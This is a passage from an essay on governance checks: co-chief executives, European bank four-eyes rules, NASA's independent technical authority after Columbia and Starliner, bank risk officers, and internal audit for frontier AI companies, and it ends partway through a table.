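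Madison hoped that rival officials would expose each other's abuses, but Hamilton expected rivals within one executive to accuse each other until nobody knew whom to believe. His objection is strong when two people decide in private, but much weaker if each has to approve or refuse in writing, because the public can then find out who agreed to what.

### Research In Motion and Atlassian

Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian company that made the BlackBerry phone, had two chief executives for about 20 years. Mike Lazaridis ran engineering and products, and Jim Balsillie ran sales and finance. Balsillie told Freakonomics Radio that they talked every day, shared an office at first and knew each other's voicemail passwords. In 2007 RIM became the most valuable company in Canada, worth $67 billion.

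Then Apple's iPhone attracted customers who wanted an expensive phone, and Google's free software let other companies sell cheap ones. Balsillie decided that the phone business had no future and wanted to build on RIM's messaging service, while Lazaridis wanted to invest more in phones. Until then, each had mostly run his own half of the company, but this choice affected both halves and neither man would give way.

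According to Balsillie, the dispute went to the board, which chose phones over the messaging plan. Both men stepped down as co-chief executives in January 2012. Balsillie left the company that year and Lazaridis the next. Annual sales fell from $20 billion in 2011 to $2 billion in 2016, though nobody knows whether the messaging plan would have done better.

Lazaridis declined an interview, so this is Balsillie's account. Balsillie still favours shared leadership and thinks the board should have refused to pick a side until he or Lazaridis gave in. But RIM would have kept making phones in the meantime, so waiting would have favoured Lazaridis.

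The two men therefore blocked each other on the most important decision they faced, but they were less effective as a check on misconduct. In 2009 both settled with Canadian and American regulators over stock options that RIM had backdated to days when its share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. Both had received some of them, so neither had much reason to object.

Mike Cannon-Brookes and Scott Farquhar had a longer partnership. They founded the Australian software company Atlassian in 2002 and ran it together until Farquhar stepped down in August 2024, keeping a seat on the board, according to Atlassian's *Shareholder Letter Q3 FY24* (2024). In later years, Cannon-Brookes ran products and engineering while Farquhar ran sales and marketing. Each had done the whole job at some point, so each understood the other's work.

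Farquhar told Freakonomics Radio that if he couldn't convince Cannon-Brookes of an idea, there was probably a good reason. This amounts to an informal veto, but neither man described stopping a plan the other was determined to carry out. During the 2008 financial crisis they quickly agreed to freeze pay rises and pause hiring.

Their shareholders' agreement required them to play scissors, paper, rock if they could not agree. This gives neither partner the last word and encourages them to compromise. Suppose each partner values getting his way at 10, losing at 0 and a compromise at 6. Playing the game is worth 5 on average, so both would rather compromise. But the game would protect poorly against abuse. If one partner proposed something dishonest and the other refused, the plan would still go ahead half the time.

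Both companies mostly avoided disputes by dividing the work, as Hamilton thought the consuls had. Goldman Sachs did much the same when it had two chiefs, one of whom oversaw investment banking, according to RIT's *Research Insights*. Dividing the work makes a partnership easier, but a partner who stays out of the other's half is less likely to notice problems there.

### Studies of co-chief executives

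*Is It Time to Consider Co-CEOs?* (Feigen, Jenkins and Warendh, *Harvard Business Review*, 2022) examined 87 public companies with co-chief executives. Of 2,200 large companies listed between 1996 and 2020, fewer than 100 had co-chief executives. Shareholders in the 87 companies earned an average of 9.5% a year while the pair was in charge, compared with 6.9% for each company's relevant index. Nearly 60% of the companies beat their index. If each company had an even chance of doing so, a result that good would occur by luck about one time in 20.

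Feigen and colleagues urged caution because the sample was small. They also did not adjust for other differences between the companies. For example, some co-chiefs founded fast-growing companies that might have done as well under either founder alone. Because the comparison covers only the years when the pair was in charge, it misses any later losses their decisions caused.

*It Takes Two* (Arena, Ferris and Unlu, 2011) proposed that mutual monitoring by co-chiefs can substitute for monitoring by the board or outside investors. Its sample had more than 100 cases, according to Chief Executive's *Two for the Road*. Companies with co-chiefs tended to have less independent boards, fewer shares held by large institutions, less debt and more mergers.

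Investors reacted well when companies announced co-chiefs. To reduce the selection problem, Arena and colleagues also used propensity scores to compare similar companies. These scores estimate how likely each company was to have co-chiefs, given its other characteristics. Companies with co-chiefs still had higher market values.

This is better evidence than a comparison with an index, but it can't account for characteristics missing from the data, and it doesn't show the monitoring itself. Co-chiefs may make an independent board less necessary, as the theory implies, but two founders who control a company might also choose a weak board to avoid oversight.

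Krause, Priem and Love (2015), in *Who's in charge here?*, compared 71 pairs of co-chief executives at public companies in the United States. They measured each partner's power by salary, time at the company, share ownership and whether they chaired the board, as strategy+business' *Who's the Boss?* explains. They also controlled for debt, number of employees, acquisitions and the independence of the board. Companies with evenly matched pairs performed relatively badly. Performance improved as the gap in power between the partners grew, but fell once the gap became very large.

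The direction of cause is uncertain, because a partner who gets the credit for good results may gain power. But the finding fits what others have observed. Fortune (2020) describes research by Zhao and Lindred Greer, who found that powerful people working together may fear for their own position and move against each other preemptively. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, told Freakonomics Radio that at Netflix and Salesforce it was always clear which co-chief executive was really in charge.

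Krause and colleagues' results are compatible with those of the other studies, although Gausling's review of this research treats theirs as the one dissenting study in a small field that mostly favours co-chiefs. Companies with co-chiefs could do better than others on average, and could do best when one partner leads. Having one partner lead may be good for shareholders, but it weakens the mutual check because the junior partner is in a weak position to refuse. None of the three studies measured whether co-chiefs prevent misconduct.

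### Who stands above the pairs of 2025 and 2026

Oracle promoted Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia to co-chief executives in September 2025 (Oracle, 2025). Larry Ellison, the company's founder, remained chair and chief technology officer (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and owned about 40% of the shares. Fortune (2025) suggested that he was in effect the executive chair. Oracle had used this arrangement before, and Feigen and colleagues credit a strong executive chairman with settling disagreements between co-chiefs there and at the German software company SAP.

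Spotify and Comcast announced pairs of co-chief executives at about the same time, according to HR Grapevine (2025). At Spotify, Gustav Söderström and Alex Norström took over from the founder, Daniel Ek, in January 2026, but Ek became executive chairman. At Comcast, Mike Cavanagh joined Brian Roberts, who also chaired the board and held a third of the shareholder votes.

The Comcast pair will not last long. In June 2026 the company announced that it would split in two, with Cavanagh running NBCUniversal and Michael Angelakis running Comcast (Estrada, 2026, *Comcast’s split brings former CFO Michael Angelakis back as CEO*). Roberts will stay involved in both.

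Paramount plans to have two co-chief executives with openly unequal powers. David Ellison, Larry Ellison's son, chose Ynon Kreiz to share the role with him once the company's merger with Warner Bros. Discovery closes. According to Paramount's *Chairman and CEO David Ellison Announces Ynon Kreiz Co-CEO* (2026), Ellison will be responsible for strategy, creative direction and capital allocation, and Kreiz for daily management. The businesses will report to both, but Ellison will also chair the board.

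Barclays says it has named co-chiefs for its investment bank from February 2027, who will work under the group's chief executive. The investment firm CVC has named two people to succeed its sole chief executive in 2028, KSL reports in *CVC names Todd Sisitsky, Peter Rutland as co-CEOs, effective 2028*. That pair may be more equal, since neither is a founder or the other's current boss.

### The four-eyes rule in European banks

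Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, regulators may license a bank only if at least two people "effectively direct" its business, though they need not be equals. The rule dates from 1977, and bankers call it the four-eyes principle, a name they also use for requiring a second employee to approve a payment or a trade. The people in charge must have a good reputation and enough knowledge and experience. If a bank stops meeting these conditions, the regulator can withdraw its licence.

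The main danger is a dominant banker who can lend to friends, hide losses or gamble with depositors' money because nobody else at the top knows enough to object. Under British regulators' guidance on the rule, at least two people must take part in every major decision about strategy, and each must be able to detect and resist dishonesty or recklessness by the other. A second director who decides only a few matters does not count. This rules out the strict division of labour that keeps many co-chiefs on good terms.

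But a chief executive and a finance director can satisfy the rule even if one is the other's boss. The directive gives neither a veto over the other, and the same board may appoint both. The second person has a motive to object partly because the regulator can end the career of a director who goes along with abuse.

The rule's benefit is hard to measure because it applies to every bank in the EU, so there are no similar banks without it for comparison. Many European banks that got into trouble in 2008 had several people in charge, which suggests the rule does little when they all make the same mistake.

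### Who breaks a tie

Some deadlocks need no tie-breaker. If a bank's two directors must both approve a loan and one refuses, the bank doesn't make the loan. The bank may lose a good customer, but the refusal has stopped a possible abuse and nobody had to overrule anyone. The AI company Anthropic requires a joint decision from its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, which could work the same way if a disagreement counts as a refusal.

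A mutual veto works only when doing nothing is safe. Hannibal kept marching while Rome's consuls disagreed, and RIM's competitors did not wait for its co-chief executives, Jim Balsillie and Mike Lazaridis, to agree. When inaction is dangerous, either partner can do harm by refusing consent, and the one who prefers the status quo has the advantage. Something has to settle the disagreement, whether a superior, a game of chance or an election that replaces both partners.

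A superior who can break ties has influence even before a dispute begins. If Oracle's two chiefs disagree and one knows that Ellison shares his view, that chief has no reason to compromise and the other has little reason to keep arguing, so Ellison may never need to say anything. Ellison also chairs the board and holds a large block of votes, which gives him great influence over whether either chief keeps the job. Within the company, this makes him close to a supreme guardian, although courts, regulators and other shareholders still limit what he can do.

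A board can hold less power than this if it rarely steps in. Feigen and colleagues advise boards to hear a dispute between co-chiefs only when both bring it together. Neither can then go to the board alone to win an argument, so both have more reason to settle it themselves. But either one can prolong a deadlock by refusing to go to the board, and the board must then let it continue or take the decision away from them.

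## NASA's independent technical authority after the Columbia accident

Some organisations have an independent safety function, a group that judges the risks of the work and reports outside the chain of command responsible for output or schedule. NASA, the American space agency, set out to create one after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Investigators had already told the agency to do this in 1986, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger.

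### How schedule and safety came under the same managers

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident wanted a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. The agency created an office at headquarters, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that it fell short of what the commission had intended. The head of the office set policy and gave advice but did not run safety work, and safety staff at the space centres still depended for funding on the programmes they oversaw. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

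By 2003 the managers of the Shuttle programme controlled its schedule, cost, safety and technical requirements. They also controlled waivers, which are written permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. The programme listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

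Programmes paid the space centres for safety work, so a programme's budget partly determined how closely it was monitored. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters on safety. Before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters, in which he assessed his own work.

NASA had also promised to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. In October 2002, insulating foam had broken off a shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of its booster rockets. Managers had always classified foam loss from that part of the tank as an anomaly, but this time they instead assigned someone to study it, with a deadline after the next launch.

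### Why the requests for images failed

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later a large piece of foam struck its left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Over the next few days, engineers made three separate requests for military images of the wing in orbit. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, made one of them in an e-mail to an engineering manager at Johnson Space Center.

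Wayne Hale and Lambert Austin, the managers who had received the other two requests, contacted the Defense Department without asking Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that Ham probably then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they said no, but she did not ask the team analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

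Rocha's team then learned that it would have to show a "mandatory need", a phrase its members could not define. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the images they wanted for assessing it. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

A manager in the headquarters safety office raised the subject of images with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, who said he would defer to the Shuttle managers. Near the end of the flight a senior official accepted an offer of military images, provided that taking them did not interfere with the mission, but nobody took any.

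Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, which gave her a reason not to look too closely at the foam. A finding that foam was dangerous could have delayed that flight and then Node 2. Most of her questions about the foam concerned the next mission. In an e-mail she called the case for flying after the October strike "lousy", although she had attended the meeting that accepted it and had not objected.

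It is hard to know how much the schedule affected Ham's decision. She and other managers seem to have sincerely believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle, and she thought that nothing could be done for the crew if it had, though investigators later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible. But sincere belief doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a manager under pressure to launch may find it easy to believe that a problem is harmless and may not be able to tell why.

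### What the investigators recommended

In Recommendation 7.5-1, the board called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, and nobody else could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Warwick reported for Flightglobal that board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under this arrangement, the Shuttle managers could not have downgraded the October foam strike by themselves.

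The board also recommended putting the Shuttle's safety staff under the headquarters safety office. It discussed a 2002 proposal to give a safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight. The board thought the proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent safety body should be able to halt launch preparations.

The board's main model was the US Navy, whose nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. To relax a requirement, a manager in the Navy's submarine safety programme needs approval from both the organisation that sets it and a separate one that checks compliance. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones.

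This evidence is suggestive, but the rockets and their customers may have differed in other ways. The Navy also trained its people intensively in the lessons of past accidents and kept the director of its reactor programme in office for at least eight years. Its record shows that separate technical authority can coexist with excellent safety, but is weaker evidence of how much the separation contributed.

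### Who owns a requirement and who can waive it

NASA first gave the new authority to individual engineers, called technical warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's orbiter, and others for an engineering discipline across the agency. Any departure from the requirements in their area needed their approval. They did not report to programme managers, and headquarters paid for their work from a common fund.

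Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) lists the principles behind the scheme, including that the authority should act as an individual rather than an organisation. This answered Hamilton's objection to plural executives, since everyone would know who had approved a waiver. Hale, who now chaired the shuttle's mission management team, praised the warrant holders' independent evaluation, but others complained privately about how long it took.

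A task group overseeing NASA's return to flight concluded in its report, posted on SpaceRef, that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. Seven members added a more critical account. They thought NASA should have compared the recommendations with other ways of reducing risk before promising to carry them all out.

Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, soon replaced the warrants with a system based in the existing engineering departments. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the administrator delegates authority to the chief engineer, the safety chief and the chief health and medical officer, who delegate it to people at the space centres. In a typical project, the engineering authority is the project's own chief engineer. The centre's engineering department appraises this person's performance, and their salary comes from outside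 the project. The project pays the engineers who do the detailed work, so they cannot hold the authority.

The power to waive a requirement normally belongs to whoever set it. Suppose NASA's standards require a pressure tank to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and a project decides to build one that withstands twice that pressure. The project set the extra margin, so it can drop it later without the technical authority's permission. But it needs a waiver from the technical authority to go below 1.5, and a refusal is binding. The project can then accept the refusal, withdraw the request or appeal.

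This arrangement protects the agency's requirements better than the old system did, but the people who hold the authority are closer to the projects than the board had proposed. The rules even allowed a project's chief engineer to manage its systems engineering, which gave one person both roles in some decisions. NASA recognised that people might "grade" their own work, so it required the agency's chief engineer to approve each double appointment, and a second engineer to agree to changes in requirements set at the level of the person holding both jobs.

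### Being heard, escalating and blocking

Objectors may have any of three powers, which people often confuse. *Being heard* means the decision-maker has to consider the objection. *Escalating* means sending the decision to someone more senior. *Blocking* means the action cannot go ahead without the objector's consent.

At NASA, members of a project's review board have a right to be heard. Any employee can record a formal dissent and ask higher management for a ruling. If a technical authority and a project manager can't agree, they take the dispute to the next level of both their chains of command, and up to the administrator if necessary. But technical authorities can block only departures from requirements they own, and someone above them can overrule the refusal.

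Escalating a decision does not necessarily delay it. NASA's guidance allows a manager to go ahead despite a technical authority's dissent as long as the next level knows about it, although NASA prefers to settle the matter first. Suppose a chief engineer objects on Monday to a test planned for Wednesday, and the senior officials can't meet until Friday. If the test needs a waiver, it has to wait. Otherwise the manager can run it on Wednesday, before the officials consider the objection.

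NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a set of slides, lists the refusal of Columbia's images as one reason for the system. Under the new rules, Rocha could have forced that question up to the administrator during the 16-day flight, but only by going over his managers' heads, which he avoided doing in 2003. He still could not have obtained the images over the managers' refusal, because declining to take a photograph doesn't require a waiver.

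The project management and technical authority chains both end with the administrator, who delegated the technical authority. They are separate at lower levels, where a project manager cannot dismiss an engineer who refuses a waiver, but the administrator is responsible for both schedule and safety across the agency. Within NASA, the administrator resembles Hobbes's sovereign, except that the president can dismiss the administrator and Congress controls the agency's budget.

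### The vote on Discovery in 2006

Shuttle flights resumed in July 2005 with Discovery, whose fuel tank shed a one-pound piece of foam that missed the shuttle. NASA removed the part of the tank that had shed it. That left 37 smaller pieces of foam, called ice-frost ramps, which covered the brackets holding pipes and cables to the tank. Engineers thought these would shed no more than 0.2 pounds at a time but could not prove it, according to Spaceflight Now.

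NASA tried a new ramp design, but a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design lost only a little foam. The engineers were divided, so Griffin decided in April 2006 to fly the old ramps while work on a better design continued, SpaceNews reports. O'Connor, still the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, disagreed with his decision.

They objected again at the mission's flight readiness review, which ended on 17 June. Both voted against launching STS-121 and declined to endorse the flight on the official certificate. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first because falling foam could destroy the shuttle. Propulsion engineers from three space centres agreed. In a risk assessment quoted in NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006), they warned that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program" and called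 the risk unacceptable.

O'Connor told reporters that he had also voted as he did to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. He was using his vote to take the decision away from the Shuttle managers, to whom he had left the question of Columbia's images in 2003.

Griffin decided to launch. Harwood (2006), in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*, reports that Griffin did not accept the rating of the danger as "probable/catastrophic". He also thought that the crew would survive even if foam damaged the shuttle, because they could inspect it in orbit and shelter on the space station until NASA brought them home. And he worried that a long delay would squeeze the remaining station flights into less time before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, creating more of the schedule pressure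 that had contributed to the Columbia accident.

O'Connor and Scolese had recommended against the flight, but they did not try to stop it once Griffin had approved it. In a joint statement that NASA (2006) released two days after the review, they said that the ramps still needed redesigning but that they believed the crew could return safely.

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July, but this doesn't settle who was right. The propulsion engineers were warning about the risk over the life of the programme rather than on a single flight. Suppose the ramps had an even chance of destroying a shuttle in the next 17 flights, with the same risk each time. The chance on any one flight would then be about 4%, so Discovery would have had about a 96% chance of surviving the ramps even if the dissenters were right.

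The dissent did not change the decision, but it forced Griffin to take responsibility for it and explain his reasons in public. It also did not ruin the senior dissenters' careers, since O'Connor kept his job for five more years and Scolese became acting administrator in 2009. This is encouraging, although a junior engineer might not expect the same treatment.

O'Connor could have grounded Discovery if he had held one of the three keys proposed in 2002. Whether that would have been safer is debatable. The new ramps had done worse than the old ones in the wind tunnel, so NASA had nothing better ready to fly, and Griffin was right that delay has risks too. A safety chief with no responsibility for the schedule might give those risks too little weight. The best argument for a key is that Griffin was responsible for finishing the space station, so he had some of the same conflict of interest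 as Ham. He also set the agency's priorities, and no one else at NASA could overrule him.

### Starliner's launch and its return without a crew

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the space station for NASA. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew on its first crewed test in June 2024, expecting to be away for eight to 14 days. The capsule was leaking helium, and several of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. Boeing argued for weeks that the astronauts could safely come home in it, but some NASA engineers were not convinced.

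On 24 August 2024, after a review by the agency's senior officials, NASA administrator Bill Nelson announced that Starliner would return without astronauts Wilmore and Williams. The empty capsule landed safely in New Mexico in September, 93 days after launch. The two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

Dissent probably affected this decision. NASA had planned to bring the astronauts back in Starliner, and by early August its managers were saying openly that their teams disagreed about the risk. But the evidence was also changing. According to NASA, the decision followed a review of flight data and ground tests of the thrusters, so it is hard to separate the effect of the objections from the effect of the results. There is also no sign that a technical authority had to block a crewed return, since senior officials chose the cautious option themselves.

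Caution was also easier than in 2003. The Starliner astronauts were on a station with supplies, and another company's spacecraft could collect them, whereas Columbia's crew could not reach the station and was running out of supplies. The empty Starliner's safe landing doesn't show that the objectors were wrong, just as Discovery's landing didn't show that Griffin was right.

The later investigation was much more critical of NASA. The agency chartered an independent team in February 2025 and published its report a year later. NASA now classed the flight as a "Type A mishap", the category that includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), the investigators blamed the agency's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) adds that they found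 breakdowns in communication and unprofessional conduct during the mission. A formal right to be heard is least useful in these conditions, because people may suffer personally for using it.

Starliner had also had thruster trouble on an uncrewed test flight in 2022. According to Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*, NASA acknowledged in its announcement that it had nevertheless accepted the capsule and launched two astronauts in it. The agency's checks did not prevent that launch, although they later kept the astronauts from returning in Starliner.

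One likely reason is the burden of proof. Before the launch, an objector would have had to argue that the thrusters might fail again, but by August everyone had seen several fail. Rocha's team faced a similar problem in 2003, when managers wanted proof of danger before they would investigate. The power to refuse a waiver reverses that burden because the project has to justify departing from a requirement, though this only helps with dangers that a requirement already covers.

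## Risk officers in banks and the same design for AI companies

NASA is a single agency, so its record can't show whether independent safety functions usually work. Banks provide better evidence because hundreds of them have risk departments of varying strength, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at once.

### The three lines

Most large banks split responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines model. Business units, such as lending teams and trading desks, are accountable for the risks they take. A risk function, usually led by a chief risk officer, measures those risks and challenges the business units. Internal audit checks whether both are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

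Suppose a bank lends no more than £100 million to any one property developer, and a lending team wants to lend one £150 million. The team must argue for an exception, which the risk officers can refuse or, at many banks, send to a committee. The internal auditors take no part in the decision. A year later they might examine a sample of large loans, find that the risk officers had approved most exceptions without checking the property valuations, and report this to the board's audit committee.

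The auditors can't block a loan. Whether the risk officers can block one depends on the bank, and especially on what happens when the chief executive wants to make the loan. The chief executive usually stands above both the lenders and the risk officers, much as NASA's administrator heads both of that agency's chains of command.

### Who can dismiss a chief risk officer

A chief risk officer whose job and bonus depend on the chief executive has to resist the person with the most power over his or her career. A direct line to the board helps because bad news can reach the directors without passing through the chief executive. But it helps much less if the chief executive can dismiss the officer for using it.

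Since the crisis, regulators have given boards more control over the post. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, recommended in 2015 that the board or its risk committee approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. It also said banks should announce a removal publicly and discuss the reasons with their supervisor. In the United States, Federal Reserve rules require a large bank's chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

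These rules follow Madison's reasoning about judges but are weaker than life tenure because a board that trusts its chief executive will probably approve the dismissal.

### Do stronger risk functions make banks safer?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each company's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009, using six measures:

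- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

They combined these measures into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the measures according to how they vary together.

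Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. If a company's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% lower, or 13.2% lower when they compared each company with itself over time. For a company with the average tail risk of 4.7%, that would mean a fall of about 4.4% or 4.1% instead. Companies with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

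One objection is that a cautious bank may choose both safe loans and a powerful risk officer, even if the officer changes nothing. The bias could also run the other way, because a bank planning to take big risks has more reason to hire a strong risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of both biases in banks' behavior after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The banks that suffered most had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that banks' attitudes to risk persist, which makes the first objection more serious.

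Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of permanent caution, but not of changes in the bank's appetite for risk. After a large loss or a near miss, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index after 2000 from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. One bank's appetite for risk should not affect what its peers did. A higher predicted index was still linked to lower tail risk, but banks of similar size also share markets and regulators, which could affect their risks in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result.

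It is also unclear which part of the index matters. When the study examined the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, lower tail risk in the crisis seemed to come mainly from board oversight. Neither measure was statistically significant when the study compared each bank with itself over time. The study is therefore fairly good evidence for strong risk functions in general, but not for giving the risk officer a more senior title.

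### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined the reporting line directly. They started with 372 American banks and found the necessary details for 85, mostly large ones. Shareholders in these 85 banks lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008.

After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned 24 percentage points more, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive 28 points less, than banks with neither reporting line. Having the risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference. The estimates imply that a risk committee helped only if it met more than six or seven times a year, and that a committee that met less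 often was worse than none.

These effects are huge, and probably too large to be plausible, although their direction is plausible. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have produced much of the difference. Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines. But the problem of cautious banks is worse here, because the study has no equivalent of the prediction from similar banks that Ellul and Yerramilli used.

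Aebi and colleagues recommended putting the chief executive and the risk officer at the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board. The bank would then have a kind of dual executive, with the board settling disagreements between them. They warned that this might reduce profits in normal years, which helps explain why so few banks had done it.

### Paul Moore's dismissal at HBOS

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form the British bank HBOS. Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk, says he warned in 2004 that the bank was "going too fast", with aggressive sales and lending (Risk.net, *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*). The chief executive, James Crosby, later said that the risk function had been "elevated" to report directly to him, and that he had then asked Moore to leave (Risk.net, *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*).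 Moore sued for unfair dismissal, and the bank settled out of court.

The condition of separate selection failed because the chief executive could remove the person whose job was to challenge his strategy. Moving the risk function closer to Crosby may have raised its status, but it also made it more dependent on him.

Crosby's side has some support from the accounting firm KPMG, which investigated Moore's allegations and concluded in 2005 that the bank's changes to the risk function were appropriate. But KPMG was also HBOS's auditor, so it was not an ideal judge. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, the regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had known about weak risk management at HBOS since the end of 2002, and in December 2004 it found that the group risk function still lacked the necessary influence over the business.

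HBOS failed in October 2008 and needed a public rescue. In 2015 the FCA and the PRA, the regulators that had replaced the FSA, published *The failure of HBOS plc*. They held the HBOS board ultimately responsible and criticised the FSA for not intervening in time. Crosby had sat on the FSA's board, but the regulators found no evidence that he had used the position to influence its supervision of HBOS.

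Keeping Moore might not have saved the bank. He handled regulatory risk, but the FCA and PRA blamed the failure mainly on corporate lending, overseas expansion and unstable funding. The parliamentary inquiry into HBOS, which reported in 2013, found that the group risk directors had little experience of managing risk and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. They therefore had little personal motive to resist the divisions they might later want to join.

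### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It made large bets on a few companies through swaps, contracts under which a bank pays the client any gains on a share and collects any losses. The client deposits only a fraction of the share's value as margin. If the shares fall and the client can't pay, the bank bears the rest of the loss. Credit Suisse earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020 and lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos defaulted in March 2021.

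Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate and published the firm's report that July. The investigators found that the bank's systems had detected the danger, estimating in 2020 that potential exposure to Archegos was more than 20 times the limit. A committee that included senior risk managers discussed Archegos that September and again in March 2021, but did not force Archegos to reduce its positions or deposit much more margin.

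In February 2021 a risk team within the business unit proposed stricter margin terms for Archegos. The bank's contract allowed it to impose them at three days' notice, but the team tried to negotiate, and Archegos kept cancelling the calls. During the delay, the bank paid Archegos about $2.4 billion in gains on its swaps.

The people who had the power to act did not use it, so the condition that failed was motive. The investigators found no fraud, but described a lax attitude to risk and a reluctance to have difficult conversations. An employee who confronted Archegos might have lost the bank a client, whereas nobody had faced consequences for letting it exceed its limits for months. It probably also didn't help that the head of the business unit's risk team had come from sales.

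### Silicon Valley Bank without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Its chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022, and a successor did not start for about eight months, during the fastest rise in American interest rates in decades. The bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

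The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure describes a decision that a strong risk officer should challenge. In April 2022 the bank changed its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits for longer, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller without reducing it. The review also found that senior executives' pay depended on earnings and share returns but not on any measure of risk.

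Comparable strength was the condition that failed most clearly, because there was no risk officer to oppose the chief executive. The vacancy also suggests that the position carried little power to block decisions. If important changes to the bank's risk models had required the officer's signature, the bank would have had to postpone them or fill the post quickly.

But the vacancy probably didn't cause the failure by itself, because the bank had bought many of the bonds while it still had a chief risk officer. Its board's risk committee also met 18 times in 2022. That would easily have counted as "active" in Ellul and Yerramilli's index, so frequent meetings are not enough to prevent a failure.

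### Internal audit for AI companies

AI companies have relied mainly on outside tests of particular models and on security certificates. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone checks whether a whole company follows its own safety rules. They propose adding the internal auditors of the three lines model. A chief audit executive would report directly to the board, which would approve the audit plan.

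The auditors could work at three levels. Audits of a model would check, for example, whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it can do. Audits of the surrounding systems would cover safeguards such as monitoring for misuse and protecting the model from theft. Audits of governance would examine who approves a release and whether those people follow the company's rules.

Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid the longest, but they can miss failures in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and procedures but left known software flaws unrepaired until hackers used them in 2017. Model audits examine the danger more directly, but they are expensive, and they soon go out of date because people find new ways around a model's safeguards.

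What auditors can conclude depends on what they can see. Professional standards give them unrestricted access to whatever they need, but an AI company has good reason to worry about leaks. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

| Information | Examples | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | The ability to plan audits and to see who is responsible |
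| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation | Evidence that the controls are well designed |
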